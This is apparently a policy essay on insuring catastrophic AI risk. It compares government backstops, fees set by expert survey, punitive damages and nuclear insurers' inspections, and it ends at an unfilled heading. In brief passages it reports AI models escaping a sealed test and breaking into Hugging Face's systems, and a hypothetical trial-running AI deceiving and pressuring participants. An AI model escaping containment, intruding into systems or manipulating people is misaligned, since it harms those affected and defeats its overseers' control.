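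Catastrophe bonds could add some private money. Investors in these bonds earn high interest but lose their principal if a defined disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes that AI developers issue them. Catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of the cover in the cyber insurance market, partly because investors must put up all the money in advance.

The government could charge premiums for the backstop and spend them on programs to manage disruption caused by AI. It could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests, which no private evaluator could run, of how much a model helps with cyberattacks or weapons. The plan is preliminary and leaves the details to a future paper.

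The plan's main historical argument is that the government's layer of coverage under the Price-Anderson Act gave private insurers the confidence to enter the market and take on more risk. This claim has little historical support, because insurers were already offering cover before Congress passed the Act and offered more as the federal indemnity shrank. Many of the plan's contributors work for insurers or AI developers, which would benefit from a government backstop.

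CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop but to enact it in stages. The government would first collect data on AI incidents, and state regulators would identify which losses companies can't insure. Congress could then decide whether to create a backstop and how large to make it. CSIS argues that if Abraham and Sharkey are right, the backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing.

Treating a promise to cover someone's losses as worthless unless the losses occur repeats the mistake Heyes corrected in the nuclear debate. A backstop that Congress has announced but not enacted may even combine the drawbacks of having a backstop and having none, because developers could start to count on a rescue before agreeing to anything in return.

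The argument for waiting is that a backstop designed without data might cover the wrong losses, but the history of terrorism insurance supports acting sooner. Britain set up its terrorism pool in 1993 after bombings in London had driven reinsurers away, and Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002, the year after the September 11 attacks. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) considers a backstop of this kind the structure best able to pay for an extreme loss but the one with the weakest political prospects, because no AI disaster has yet forced the government and insurers to agree on one. Drafting the law now would at least spare Congress from having to write it in the weeks after a disaster.

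The table sets the proposals beside the nuclear scheme.

| | Developer's or owner's insurance | Industry layer | Government layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power today | $500 million | $15.8 billion | None promised |
| Trout, 2024 | Compulsory, with a cap on liability that need not be far above $200 billion | Insurers combine their capacity, or developers form a mutual | Compulsory indemnity for uninsurable losses |
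| Stetler | Compulsory | Pool for recurring, smaller losses | Reinsurance for rare, very large losses |
| *Underwriting the Agent Economy* | Private insurance, part of a private market able to bear losses in the low tens of billions | Mutual, with catastrophe bonds | Losses above the private layers |
| CSIS | About $500 million | Low tens of billions | Losses above the industry's money, once Congress acts |

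CSIS credits its dollar amounts to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, but that plan gives the $500 million figure only for the first layer of nuclear power coverage. The second nuclear layer is about $13 billion. The "low tens of billions" is the plan's estimate of what private markets can bear. The plan's diagram of layers for AI is only illustrative, so no one has yet worked out how large each layer should be.

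### A $100 billion cyberattack

Suppose a criminal gang uses a developer's model to find a flaw in widely used business software and write a program that spreads through it. The program shuts down hospitals, banks and factories in a dozen countries and does $100 billion of damage, about ten times as much as the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017. Suppose also that Congress has enacted the 2026 design with CSIS's amounts, and that five frontier developers equally share an industry layer of $20 billion.

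| Source of money | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's insurance | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Industry layer (5 × $4 billion) | $20.0 billion | $20.5 billion |
| Government | $79.5 billion | $100.0 billion |

Taxpayers pay almost 80 percent in this example, so the design is much closer to the original Price-Anderson Act of 1957, when the government's share was 89 percent, than to the present one. The nuclear industry could take over the government's share because each new reactor added to the pool, but frontier developers may remain few. If five of them replaced the government here, each would owe $19.9 billion.

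The developers might also have to pay into the pool just after a disaster had damaged their own finances. A reactor owner that did not have the accident can usually go on selling electricity, but after an AI disaster, investors might abandon every AI company at once, including the four that had done nothing wrong.

The first two layers and the backstop pay only what the developer is liable for. If a court decided that the gang alone had caused the damage, these sources would pay nothing and the victims would have to sue the gang.

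### Deciding that the scheme applies

CSIS says the law must specify in advance a category of model failure, a threshold for total losses, and an official who certifies that an event qualifies. The cyberattack easily exceeds the loss threshold, but it may not count as a model failure because the model did what its user asked. Trout's criteria would handle it better because they can be based on the kind of threat or the damage to critical infrastructure, without requiring a malfunction.

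Someone would still have to show that AI had played a part. A reactor accident releases radiation that instruments can measure, but the gang's program might look like one that people had written. The blogger aashishreddy suggests that developers might have to keep enough information to reconstruct what happened, and that the law might have to presume causation in some cases. A presumption would help victims but could also cover attacks in which AI made little difference, since skilled gangs managed without it before.

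Vague wording about which losses are covered would be expensive. After the NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers disputed whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses. They settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* finds that catastrophe bonds, which have worked well for natural disasters, face the same problem with AI because there is no agreed measure of an AI disaster.

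The law would also have to define a single event. Suppose 50 gangs used the same model in separate attacks, each costing $2 billion. If the attacks counted as one event, the government would pay $79.5 billion, as before. If they counted as 50 events and the limits applied to each, insurers and developers would owe the full $100 billion and the government nothing. The nuclear scheme has a milder version of this problem when an accident damages several reactors, as at Fukushima.

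### Misuse and open models

A reactor has one licensed operator, which controls the plant and can shut it down. AI has a comparable operator in some cases. In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its models had escaped from a sealed test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No customer or outside criminal was involved, so the developer was also the operator. Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI, asked it for a full log of what the models had done and $100 million worth of computing for community defenses. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its study.

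In the cyberattack example, the gang is the user and the developer has only partial control. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can watch for misuse and close accounts, which is some reason to make it pay. But insurers struggle to price the risk of crime, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* accepts that insurance can't replace law enforcement.

Another drawback of exclusive liability is that people could not sue a bank that harmed them by giving a model access to its payment system without basic safeguards. Reactor owners can inspect the valves they buy, whereas a developer may know little about what its customers connect to its model. The research Trout relies on suggests that this matters less as models become more autonomous, but customers still make many of the choices that determine how much damage a model can do.

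Liability is even harder to assign for open models, because anyone can download their weights, the numbers that determine a model's behavior. Users can then run the model privately and remove its safeguards, and the original developer can't see or stop misuse. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. The company may clearly be liable for bad advice, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled.

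If the law made the original developer pay for harm caused by altered versions of its model, the developer might stop releasing open models. If the person who altered the model had to pay instead, victims would often have a claim against someone with no money. Trout's compute threshold avoids part of this dilemma by charging the developer when it trains the model, before anyone knows who will use it. But altering a large model can take much less computing than training it, so a person who removes the safeguards could stay below the threshold.

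### Losses across many policies and countries

Ordinary insurance excludes nuclear accidents, so nearly all the claims from one go to the nuclear scheme. Victims of an AI cyberattack would first claim on their own cyber and business insurance. If those insurers then tried to recover their payouts from the developer, much of the government's $79.5 billion could go to insurers that had already collected premiums for the risk.

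CSIS leaves open which losses its backstop should cover. It recommends a scheme like Price-Anderson, which pays for liability, but elsewhere describes federal reinsurance like that for terrorism, which reimburses insurers for their customers' losses. In the cyberattack, the choice between them could determine whether anyone receives federal money. Reinsurance for the victims' insurers could pay even if the developer owed nothing, but it would not help uninsured victims.

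The exclusions that CSIS worries about are one way to make the nuclear approach work for AI. If ordinary policies excluded catastrophic AI failures, those claims would go to a single scheme, and insurers would know how much they could lose. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* advises insurers to exclude losses caused by failures at the companies that supply AI models, at least for now. But nuclear damage is easier to recognize than damage caused by AI. If most criminals come to use AI, a broad exclusion for AI-assisted attacks would remove much of the coverage companies want from cyber insurance.

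Price-Anderson sends every lawsuit to one federal court, but Congress can't do that with claims that victims bring in other countries, such as Germany or Japan. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* notes that countries disagree about which court should hear a case, which law applies and how much compensation is fair, and that some have weak courts or insurance markets.

Suppose 60 percent of the damage in the example falls outside the United States and Congress covers only American victims. Insurance and the industry layer would pay about half of the $40 billion in American losses, and taxpayers would pay the other $19.5 billion. Foreign victims could still sue over their $60 billion in their own countries, where a court might ignore the American cap and seize whatever the developer owned there. Covering foreign victims too would solve that problem, but American taxpayers would pay for most of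 the damage abroad. If the gang had used a model from a foreign developer outside the scheme, no developer would have paid premiums for the risk.

The nuclear treaties deal with some of this by having several governments provide cover jointly. This was easier to arrange for nuclear power because a reactor stays in one place. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* argues that governments competing to lead in AI are unlikely to agree to anything similar. It also raises the question of why the public should insure a private technology whose public benefits are less clear than those of vaccines.

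### Conditions without a license

The Price-Anderson Act relies heavily on licensing. Because reactors must be licensed, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission knows who owns each one and can make an owner's license depend on meeting its obligations under the Act. Frontier AI developers in the United States need no such license, so an AI scheme would need another way to identify its members and make them pay.

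Trout's threshold could serve as a substitute, since a developer would have to join before it trained a sufficiently large model. The government would need to be able to detect and stop large training runs. A bipartisan draft bill from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would instead require cutting-edge model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a licensed verifier, a private body that checks their safety practices every six months. Each violation could cost $1 million per day. Congress could require the same developers to carry insurance, but the bill licenses the verifiers, not the developers or their models, and it would not cover a small company with a dangerous model.

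CSIS supports both verifiers and a backstop. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the verifier idea, paid for the study. Some versions of the idea would undercut the backstop. An Ohio bill, which CSIS calls the reference text for a mature law of this kind, would presume that a verified developer is not liable for harms in the category the verifier checked. A victim could overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the developer engaged in intentional misconduct, lied to the verifier, or concealed risks it discovered later.

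If that rule covered the $100 billion cyberattack, a careless but honest developer would probably owe nothing, so its insurer, the industry pool and the government would have no liability to pay for. Congress would have to exempt catastrophic harms from any such presumption before it created a compensation scheme based on developers' liability.

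## Charging for the share of the risk that government carries

In the example of the $100 billion cyberattack, the government would pay $79.5 billion. If such an attack has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the government's promise costs taxpayers an expected $795 million a year. The government could charge developers for this, and the method it uses to set the charge matters as much for safety as the amount.

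The firm in the earlier example pays only the first $20 billion of a $100 billion loss, so it turns down a $300 million measure that would halve the risk. The measure saves it only $100 million a year, so the firm will adopt it only if doing so also cuts the government's charge by more than $200 million. A flat charge might persuade the firm not to build the model at all, but it wouldn't persuade the firm to make the model safer. A charge proportional to the risk would fall by $400 million, so the government could underestimate the improvement by almost half and the firm would still adopt the measure.

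The U.S. government already carries part of the risk in nuclear power, terrorism insurance and space launches, but it does not price that risk well in any of them.

### Nuclear fees based on reactor power

Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 140.7 Fees*, a reactor owner pays the government up to $30 a year for each megawatt of heat the reactor is licensed to produce. The rate falls in steps to $6 as the government's indemnity shrinks. The owner of a reactor licensed for 3,000 megawatts of heat would pay $90,000 a year for a $500 million indemnity. Trout points out that a fee like this could have encouraged owners to be careful only about how powerful a reactor to build.

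The federal indemnity for large reactors effectively ended in November 1982, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed the 80th large reactor, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report prepared for Congress. Owners still pay a fee of at least $100 a year, which the Commission spends about $45 to collect. An owner that backs its share of the industry pool with a financial statement pays $1,000. The Commission's reason for keeping a fee was its guarantee of the retrospective premiums.

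The American Nuclear Society says the Price-Anderson Act has benefited the public at minimal cost to taxpayers, and Senator McClure told Congress in 1985 that the government had paid nothing in liability claims. For commercial reactors, the government had collected fees and paid no claims, so it made money before administrative costs. The Department of Energy (2023) also calls its indemnity for nuclear weapons contractors cost-effective, but the Fernald and Rocky Flats settlements cost taxpayers hundreds of millions of dollars.

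A surplus of this kind is weak evidence that the fee was high enough. Even if all 80 reactors had run from 1957 to 1982, they would have accumulated only 2,000 reactor-years. The table assumes the $90,000 fee and the full $500 million indemnity throughout.

| Yearly chance of an accident that uses up the indemnity | Expected cost per reactor-year | Chance of no such accident in 2,000 reactor-years |
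|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | $250,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $50,000 | 82% |
| 1 in 100,000 | $5,000 | 98% |

In the top row, the fee covers little more than a third of the expected cost, yet the government still has a 37 percent chance of finishing the period with a profit. In the bottom row, the fee is 18 times the expected cost. The absence of a major accident makes the top row less likely, but it can't tell us which of the other two rows is right, and only the bottom row involves a large overcharge.

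The fees also covered only the indemnity. Reactor owners paid nothing for the liability cap, which left victims to bear any damage above it. The cap could therefore still have been a subsidy even if the government made a large profit on the fees.

### Terrorism reinsurance with no premium

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover, and the Treasury reinsures them under the Act. Insurers collected an estimated $68.3 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 through 2023, but the Act does not require them to pay a premium for the government's share of the risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026).

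After a terrorist attack, insurers pay their customers' claims and then apply to the Treasury for reimbursement. The Treasury pays only if it certifies that the attack did more than $5 million in damage and the year's insured terrorism losses exceed $200 million. Each insurer bears losses up to a deductible of 20 percent of its premiums in the covered types of insurance, and the Treasury pays 80 percent of an insurer's losses above the deductible. Once total insured losses pass $100 billion, neither the government nor the insurers owe any more (Congressional Research Service, *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*).

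The government then recovers some of its money through a surcharge on commercial insurance. The amount it must recover is

140% × (retention − losses the insurers bore)

The retention is the smaller of the total insured loss and a figure based on past premiums, which is about $53.3 billion for 2025. The table applies these rules to two attacks, assuming the affected insurers have combined deductibles of $10 billion.

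| | $40 billion attack | $100 billion attack |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers bear | $16.0 billion | $28.0 billion |
| Treasury pays | $24.0 billion | $72.0 billion |
| Policyholders repay | $33.6 billion | $35.4 billion |
| Treasury's gain or loss | $9.6 billion gain | $36.6 billion loss |

The Treasury makes a profit on the smaller attack and loses heavily on the larger one. It may recover the remaining $36.6 billion through an extra surcharge, but that surcharge can't exceed 3 percent of premiums. At 2024 premium levels, 3 percent would bring in about $9.4 billion a year, so full recovery would take about four years. GAO found that changing the retention affects the government's exposure more than changing the deductible or the 80 percent share. In the larger attack, raising the retention by $10 billion would bring in another $14 billion.

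The surcharge repays taxpayers without rewarding care, because it falls on commercial policyholders generally, including those that spent heavily on security. This may not matter much for terrorism, since the owner of an office building can install barriers but has little influence on how many attacks terrorists attempt. An AI developer has far more control over the risk the government would be covering, so free reinsurance would do more to weaken its incentive to take care.

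An official of an insurers' trade group says the program has supported billions of dollars of development "at virtually no cost to taxpayers," according to Insurance Journal's *Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Introduced in Senate Committee* (2026). The Treasury has never certified an attack under the Act or paid a claim. As with the nuclear fees, that record measures only what the government has spent and leaves out the value of its promise to pay.

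Congress has shown little interest in charging for the terrorism program. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* reports that a House committee voted 49 to 2 against an amendment that would have reduced the government's share to 70 percent and ordered a study of an annual fee. Trout wants an AI program to have an expiry date or to shift more of the risk to private companies over time. The terrorism program has shifted more of the risk to private companies, but Congress, which designed it to last three years, has postponed its expiry four times. On June 29, 2026, the House passed another extension, to the end of 2034, according to InsureReinsure's *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034* (2026).

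### Insurance requirements for space launches

Since 1988 the government and the launch industry have shared liability for harm to the public. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025), the Federal Aviation Administration estimates the "maximum probable loss" for each launch, meaning the largest loss it can reasonably expect. The operator must have insurance or other funds to cover that amount. The government pays claims above that amount, up to a much higher limit. SpaceNews reports that a defense bill extended this arrangement through September 2028. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 51 National and Commercial Space Programs*, the government must have a chance to help defend the claim and must approve any settlement before it pays.

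The FAA's insurance requirement is closer to risk-based pricing than the nuclear fee is, because an operator that makes its worst plausible accident smaller needs less insurance. But the requirement doesn't count losses above the maximum probable loss, so an operator that halves the chance of a much larger disaster must still buy the same amount. The estimates can also be wrong, even though the FAA has many launches to learn from. *US Commercial Launches of Space Nuclear Systems* (2025) cites a GAO finding that the FAA's method has at times been outdated.

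Weil suggested something similar for AI on the AXRP podcast. A regulator would estimate the most harm a model could do, and the developer could release the model only if it could buy enough insurance to cover that harm.

### Trout's AI Disaster Insurance Program

Under Trout's federal indemnity, the government would charge developers a fee for each large training run. To set the fee, an agency such as the Department of Homeland Security would first estimate how much harm various disasters would do. About once a year, it would then survey experts on questions such as how likely a model trained with a given amount of computing is to cause a particular disaster within a given time. Most respondents would be independent experts, but developers would also take part. A developer that skipped the latest survey could not train a new frontier model until it took part in the next one.

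The fee would be calculated from the survey answers. If respondents put the chance of a disaster at 0.5 percent and the government's share of the damage would be $80 billion, a fee equal to the expected cost would be $400 million. Trout expects a survey to be cheaper than having officials inspect every developer. It would also let developers reveal how dangerous they think a model is without disclosing security-sensitive details.

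Trout recommends basing the fee on effective compute, which risks repeating the mistake Trout finds in the nuclear fee. Two developers that used the same effective compute would pay the same fee, even if one had spent $300 million making its model safer. To reward care, the program would need individual fees for developers, which Trout does mention. Setting those fees would require the survey to cover particular developers or safety practices, and most independent experts know much less about those than the developers do.

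### Paying experts to answer honestly

Nobody can easily reward accurate forecasts of a disaster, because it may never happen. The Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, avoids this problem by scoring people against one another. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts how the whole group will answer. With both parts of the score weighted equally, someone who chooses answer k receives

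ln(s_k / g_k) + Σ s_j × ln(y_j / s_j)

Here s_j is the share of respondents who chose answer j, g_j is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, y_j is the respondent's own prediction, and Σ is the sum over all possible answers. The part before the plus sign rewards an answer that is more common than people predicted. The rest penalizes bad predictions and is zero for a perfect one.

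Suppose 100 experts are asked whether a model has more than a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster. Everyone predicts that 20 percent will say yes, but 30 percent do. A "yes" scores ln(0.30/0.20), or 0.41 points, and a "no" scores ln(0.70/0.80), or −0.13. Each expert also loses 0.03 points for the inaccurate prediction. "Yes" scores higher, even though most experts said no, because more of them said yes than predicted.

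Experts do better by answering honestly because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the risk is high will expect more "yes" answers than other people do, and so will expect "yes" to be surprisingly common. This works only if the expert believes that most other respondents are answering honestly.

Developers have a reason to understate the risk, since a lower estimate means a lower fee. If the fee depends on the average of 100 estimates, a developer facing a $400 million fee could save $4 million by reporting zero instead of 0.5 percent. Trout would either raise the rewards for honesty above what a developer could save by lying or ignore a developer's own answer when setting its fee. Ignoring the answer is cheaper, but it gives developers a reason to exaggerate the danger, which would raise their rivals' fees without raising their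 own.

### Collusion and shared ignorance

The formula offers little protection if everyone colludes. If all 100 respondents agree to say no and to predict that everyone will say no, each scores zero. Honest respondents also average zero with the weights used here, so the group loses nothing by colluding, and the fee collapses.

A smaller group can also distort the scores. Suppose 20 of the 100 say no but predict that 99 percent will say yes, while the other 80 answer and predict as before. "Yes" now earns −0.14 points and "no" earns 0.83, so "no" scores higher instead of "yes". The 20 lose about 3 points each for their inaccurate predictions, which they might accept if a developer stood to save enough money. Trout would fine colluders heavily and reward whistleblowers. Five developers could not form a group of 20 by themselves, but many people who understand frontier models work for developers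 or hope to.

Shared ignorance is harder to fix, because the method rewards people for reporting what they believe, and everyone may believe the same wrong thing. If all the experts have read the same papers and honestly put a 2 percent risk at 0.1 percent, the fee will be 20 times too low and the error won't show in the scores. Heyes found the same weakness in estimates of the nuclear subsidy, which assumed that insurers knew the odds of an accident. The survey may also become less reliable over time. Trout warns that the method fails if respondents base their predictions on a recent survey of one another, and would bar them from conducting one beforehand. But the government would run its own survey every year and set public fees from it, so respondents could use the previous year's fees to predict one another's answers.

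Investors could set the price instead. The catastrophe bonds that AI Frontiers describes would cost developers 10 to 14 percent of the cover each year, and investors who misjudged the risk would lose their own money. That price is an assumed expected loss of 2 percent a year plus four to six times as much to compensate investors for uncertainty. At the same rates, covering the government's $79.5 billion would cost $8 billion to $11 billion a year. Investors have no better record of AI disasters than the experts do, and the first bonds would provide only $350 million to $500 million of cover. A small bond could still help check the survey, particularly if nobody would buy it at the price implied by the experts' estimates.

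### Spending the fees on safety research

Trout would use the fees partly to help developers pay for safety research. Research that makes every company's models safer benefits rivals as much as the company that pays for it, so each developer spends too little. Trout's remedy is quadratic funding, a method that Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl described in 2019. If contributor i gives cᵢ to a project, the project receives

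(Σ √cᵢ)²

and the government pays the difference between that total and the contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the project receives (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)², or $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million by itself, the project receives $4 million and the government adds nothing. The formula treats support from several rivals as a sign that the research is useful to all of them.

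Developers could exploit this as well. A company that split its $4 million among four subsidiaries would collect the $12 million if nobody noticed. Five developers could also trade favors by each giving $1 million to each of five projects, even though each project served only one of them. The developers would spend $25 million and the government $100 million. Trout recognizes both dangers and proposes basic defenses against them. These defenses would be hard to apply to favor-trading, since five companies that genuinely wanted the same research would make the same payments. Trout says both mechanisms need more testing.

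### Weil's punitive damages

Weil would have courts estimate the risk after harm has occurred. His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial, can't recruit enough participants honestly, and deceives or pressures people into joining. A few hundred of them become ill and sue. The developer would pay for their injuries and also for the risk of catastrophe it took by releasing a system that behaved this way.

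Suppose a court finds that the system had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people when the developer released it. At $10 million per life, roughly the figure U.S. regulators use, the expected harm is $1 billion. Weil would divide that amount among the lawsuits the system could be expected to produce. This can deter the developer without a catastrophe, and in principle without any lawsuit, because a developer that expects to pay will try to avoid the smaller failures and the larger ones that resemble them.

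Trout has four objections. Courts have never used punitive damages this way, and doing so might violate constitutional due process and disrupt the rest of tort law. Smaller harms that reliably indicate uninsurable risk may be hard to find. Courts' estimates of the connection between the two would be improvised and inconsistent, and would miss much of the available information. Finally, the threat of punitive damages would be so indirect that developers might benefit more from spending on good lawyers than on safety work.

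Weil largely accepts the legal objection. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and he thinks courts are unlikely to drop that rule on their own. A state legislature could drop it, which might also ease the constitutional problem by giving companies clear notice.

Weil replies that juries' estimates don't have to be precise. If juries are as likely to overestimate as to underestimate, developers will still expect to pay about the right amount. He also argues that a court has an advantage over anyone setting a fee beforehand, because it has seen how the system failed. A tax works for carbon dioxide because every ton does the same damage, but two models of the same size can carry very different risks. This is a strong argument against a fee based on compute, but a weaker one against a fee based on each developer's practices.

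The most serious problem is the shortage of warning signs. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil explains that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can account for harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If there are 10, the limit is 10 times that loss. For a company that can insure $10 billion, the first limit is $10 trillion, equivalent to a million deaths at $10 million each, and the second is $100 billion. Accounting for human extinction at the same value per death would require 8 million near misses. Weil says that if near misses prove rare, governments may need to approve models before release.

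One real near miss, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, resembles the failed takeover that Weil offers as another example. A court applying his rule would have to estimate how much worse the break-in might have been, and the two sides' experts would probably disagree by a factor of a thousand or more.

Trout's fee has a practical advantage because it is due before training, when a developer can still change its plans, and litigation can't remove it years later. Weil's approach uses better evidence about the particular system. A legislature could adopt both, but it would have to credit the fees against any punitive damages, or developers would pay twice for the same risk. Weil rejects the Price-Anderson model for AI because a cap helps compensate victims but doesn't discourage catastrophes, though a well-priced fee would address much of that criticism.

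### A yearly exercise in estimating losses

Every approach so far depends on knowing how much damage an AI disaster would do. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose to estimate that damage by copying an exercise from the terrorism program. Each year the Treasury publishes a detailed attack scenario and requires all but the smallest insurers to calculate what they would lose, whether those losses would exceed their deductibles, and how much the government would owe. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centers in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week.

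More than 90 percent of the relevant insurers respond, and the whole terrorism program costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. One earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, led to a loss estimate of more than $240 billion. An AI version could use scenarios such as a cyberattack or an engineered disease, since insurers already know how to estimate much of the damage from these. Carpenter and colleagues argue that writing the scenarios would be worthwhile even if the loss estimates were poor, because it would make officials think about countermeasures.

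They acknowledge that an AI disaster could be global and could set off other disasters, which would be hard to capture in a scenario as specific as the Treasury's. They also point out that terrorism was considered uninsurable in 2001 and now has a thriving insurance market. That market still relies on free federal reinsurance, and the Congressional Research Service is uncertain whether cover would stay available and affordable without that support.

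Carpenter and colleagues expect the exercise to calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible catastrophes. But as they describe it, insurers estimate only what a given attack would cost, and setting a fee also requires an estimate of how likely the attack is. The exercise would fit well into Trout's program, which could take damage estimates from it and probabilities from the survey.

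### Losses that no government could pay

An indemnity is useful only if the government survives the disaster with enough money to honor it. For existential risks, Trout's fee would therefore compensate nobody. It would act as a tax on dangerous training runs, and the revenue could pay for safety research.

The size of such a tax would depend heavily on probabilities that nobody can measure. At $10 million per life, the deaths of 8 billion people would be an $80 quadrillion loss, before counting future generations. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would mean a fee of $80 billion for a single training run, which would stop almost any developer. At one in 100 million, the fee would be $800 million, which a large company might pay. In practice, the experts who chose between those two probabilities would decide whether anyone could train the model. Weil notes that a government able to judge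 a model's risk that well beforehand could simply decide whether to allow it.

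## Whether insurers and rival firms would make AI developers safer

Officials may never learn to judge a model's danger well enough to price it. Some writers would give that job to companies that could lose money in a disaster, such as insurers or the developer's rivals.

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout argues that insurers would make AI developers safer through what legal scholars call regulation by insurance. A liability cap makes the possible loss small enough for insurers to cover, and a law requiring developers to buy insurance keeps them from going without it. An insurer that could lose billions of dollars on one customer has to judge the danger before any claims arrive. It has to inspect, work out how a disaster might happen, charge careless customers more and refuse the worst ones. It also gains if the whole industry becomes safer, so it may pay for safety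 research or lobby for stricter laws.

Insurance also creates moral hazard, so insurers reduce harm only if their influence outweighs this effect. Trout cites one car insurance study that found strong evidence of moral hazard, and another in which American drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30 percent safer.

### Inspections and premiums at nuclear plants

Trout's main example is nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells reactor owners their liability coverage, employs nuclear engineers and regularly inspects plants. It gives owners its findings and recommendations, and uses the results to calculate an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to a plant's premium. The factor correlates with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reports on the same plants and with the industry's own safety index.

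The insurers' engineers can apparently tell well-run plants from badly run ones. It is less clear that the surcharge makes operators improve, because doubling the $1.1 million a year that a one-reactor site pays would add only about 0.014 cents to the cost of a kilowatt-hour from a large reactor.

Trout also credits the insurers with a better forecast than the government's. A 1981 study used premiums to estimate that insurers seemed to expect serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 reactor-years. The government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study had estimated once in 20,000 reactor-years. Trout calls the gap two orders of magnitude, though it is a factor of 50. According to Trout, a 1992 study of actual accidents showed that the insurers had been closer.

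However, premiums also cover overheads, profit and an extra charge for uncertainty, so the accident risk inferred from them is higher than the risk the insurers believed in. The 1981 study also appeared two years after Three Mile Island, so the premiums may have reflected an accident that had not happened when the government's experts made their estimate. At one serious accident in 400 reactor-years, today's 95 US reactors would have one about every four years, but the United States has had none since 1979. Reactors have probably become safer, but the insurers' figure may also have been too high, even though they were right to distrust the official estimate.

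Insurers did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island, whose owner already had liability cover. Trout concedes that skeptics have a point, but notes that nobody knows how many accidents there would have been without the insurers' inspections.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

After Three Mile Island, reactor owners realized that one company's accident could ruin them all. *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's 1996 history, describes what they did about it. When the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging details about both companies began to come out, and other owners pressed them to settle.

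Nuclear plant owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, grades them and spreads good practice. The institute relies mostly on peer pressure, but the owners' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), insures only its members and uses its inspections in setting premiums. A bad grade therefore raises an owner's premiums as well as embarrassing it.

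Trout summarizes Rees's account of the institute's most striking use of its power. A utility's chief executive and chief operating officer had ignored warnings, so the institute took those warnings to the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and both executives were removed as a result.

The case appears to be Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric. In January 1988 the institute's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's chairman that "standards of performance at the station are unacceptably low," according to the *Peach Bottom Chronology* by the watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert. The chronology lists 431 shortfalls, 141 of which involved how people did their jobs. Pate worried that poor control of radiation might spread contamination beyond the site. He also criticized the company's plan to reorganize its management, as Three Mile Island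 Alert reports elsewhere. Philadelphia Electric forwarded his letter to the Commission on January 29, with a covering note in which Austin (1988) wrote that the company believed the letter raised "no new substantive issues."

### Stricter federal regulation in the same years

Peach Bottom also shows why it is hard to say how much the institute achieved by itself. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had shut the plant in March 1987 after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. When Pate wrote, the reactors had been idle for more than nine months, and the company needed the Commission's permission to restart them. Pate's criticism was much more dangerous to the executives because the Commission could keep the plant closed.

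The Commission was also still enforcing the safety changes it had ordered after Three Mile Island. A list attached to a letter from the head of its enforcement office (Lieberman, 1989) includes control room improvements that Peach Bottom had to finish before each reactor could restart.

Federal regulation had begun to change before the accident. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) describes an alliance of utilities, the Atomic Energy Commission and a congressional committee that had benefited from the status quo. In the 1970s, new civic groups and ambitious politicians broke up the alliance and forced a new approach to regulating plants.

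The new federal rules, the institute and NEIL all put pressure on the same plants in the same period. No comparable group of American reactors faced the private inspectors without the federal ones, so nobody can measure the two effects separately. Trout doesn't claim that insurers could replace regulators, and cites research finding that the threat of more regulation helped keep the industry's own system working.

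Much of Trout's evidence on nuclear insurance comes from John Gudgel, whose *Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (2023) likewise treats insurers, power companies and the government as partners. Trout also relies on a 2021 Nuclear Regulatory Commission report to Congress, to which experts at American Nuclear Insurers contributed significantly. These experts know the subject well but have an interest in showing that their inspections work.

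The nuclear example is also weaker as an argument for a liability cap because NEIL, the mutual that attaches financial consequences to the institute's grades, covers a loss that Congress never capped. NEIL insures owners against damage to their own property, and American Nuclear Insurers reinsures part of that risk. An owner whose reactor melts down loses the plant, and the cap on liability to the public doesn't reduce that loss. Insurers already covered harm to the public before Three Mile Island, but the industry created nothing like the institute until after the accident.

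AI developers may have much less of their own property at risk. A cyberattack or an engineered virus could seriously harm millions of people without disrupting the developer's data centers.

### What happened with cyber insurance

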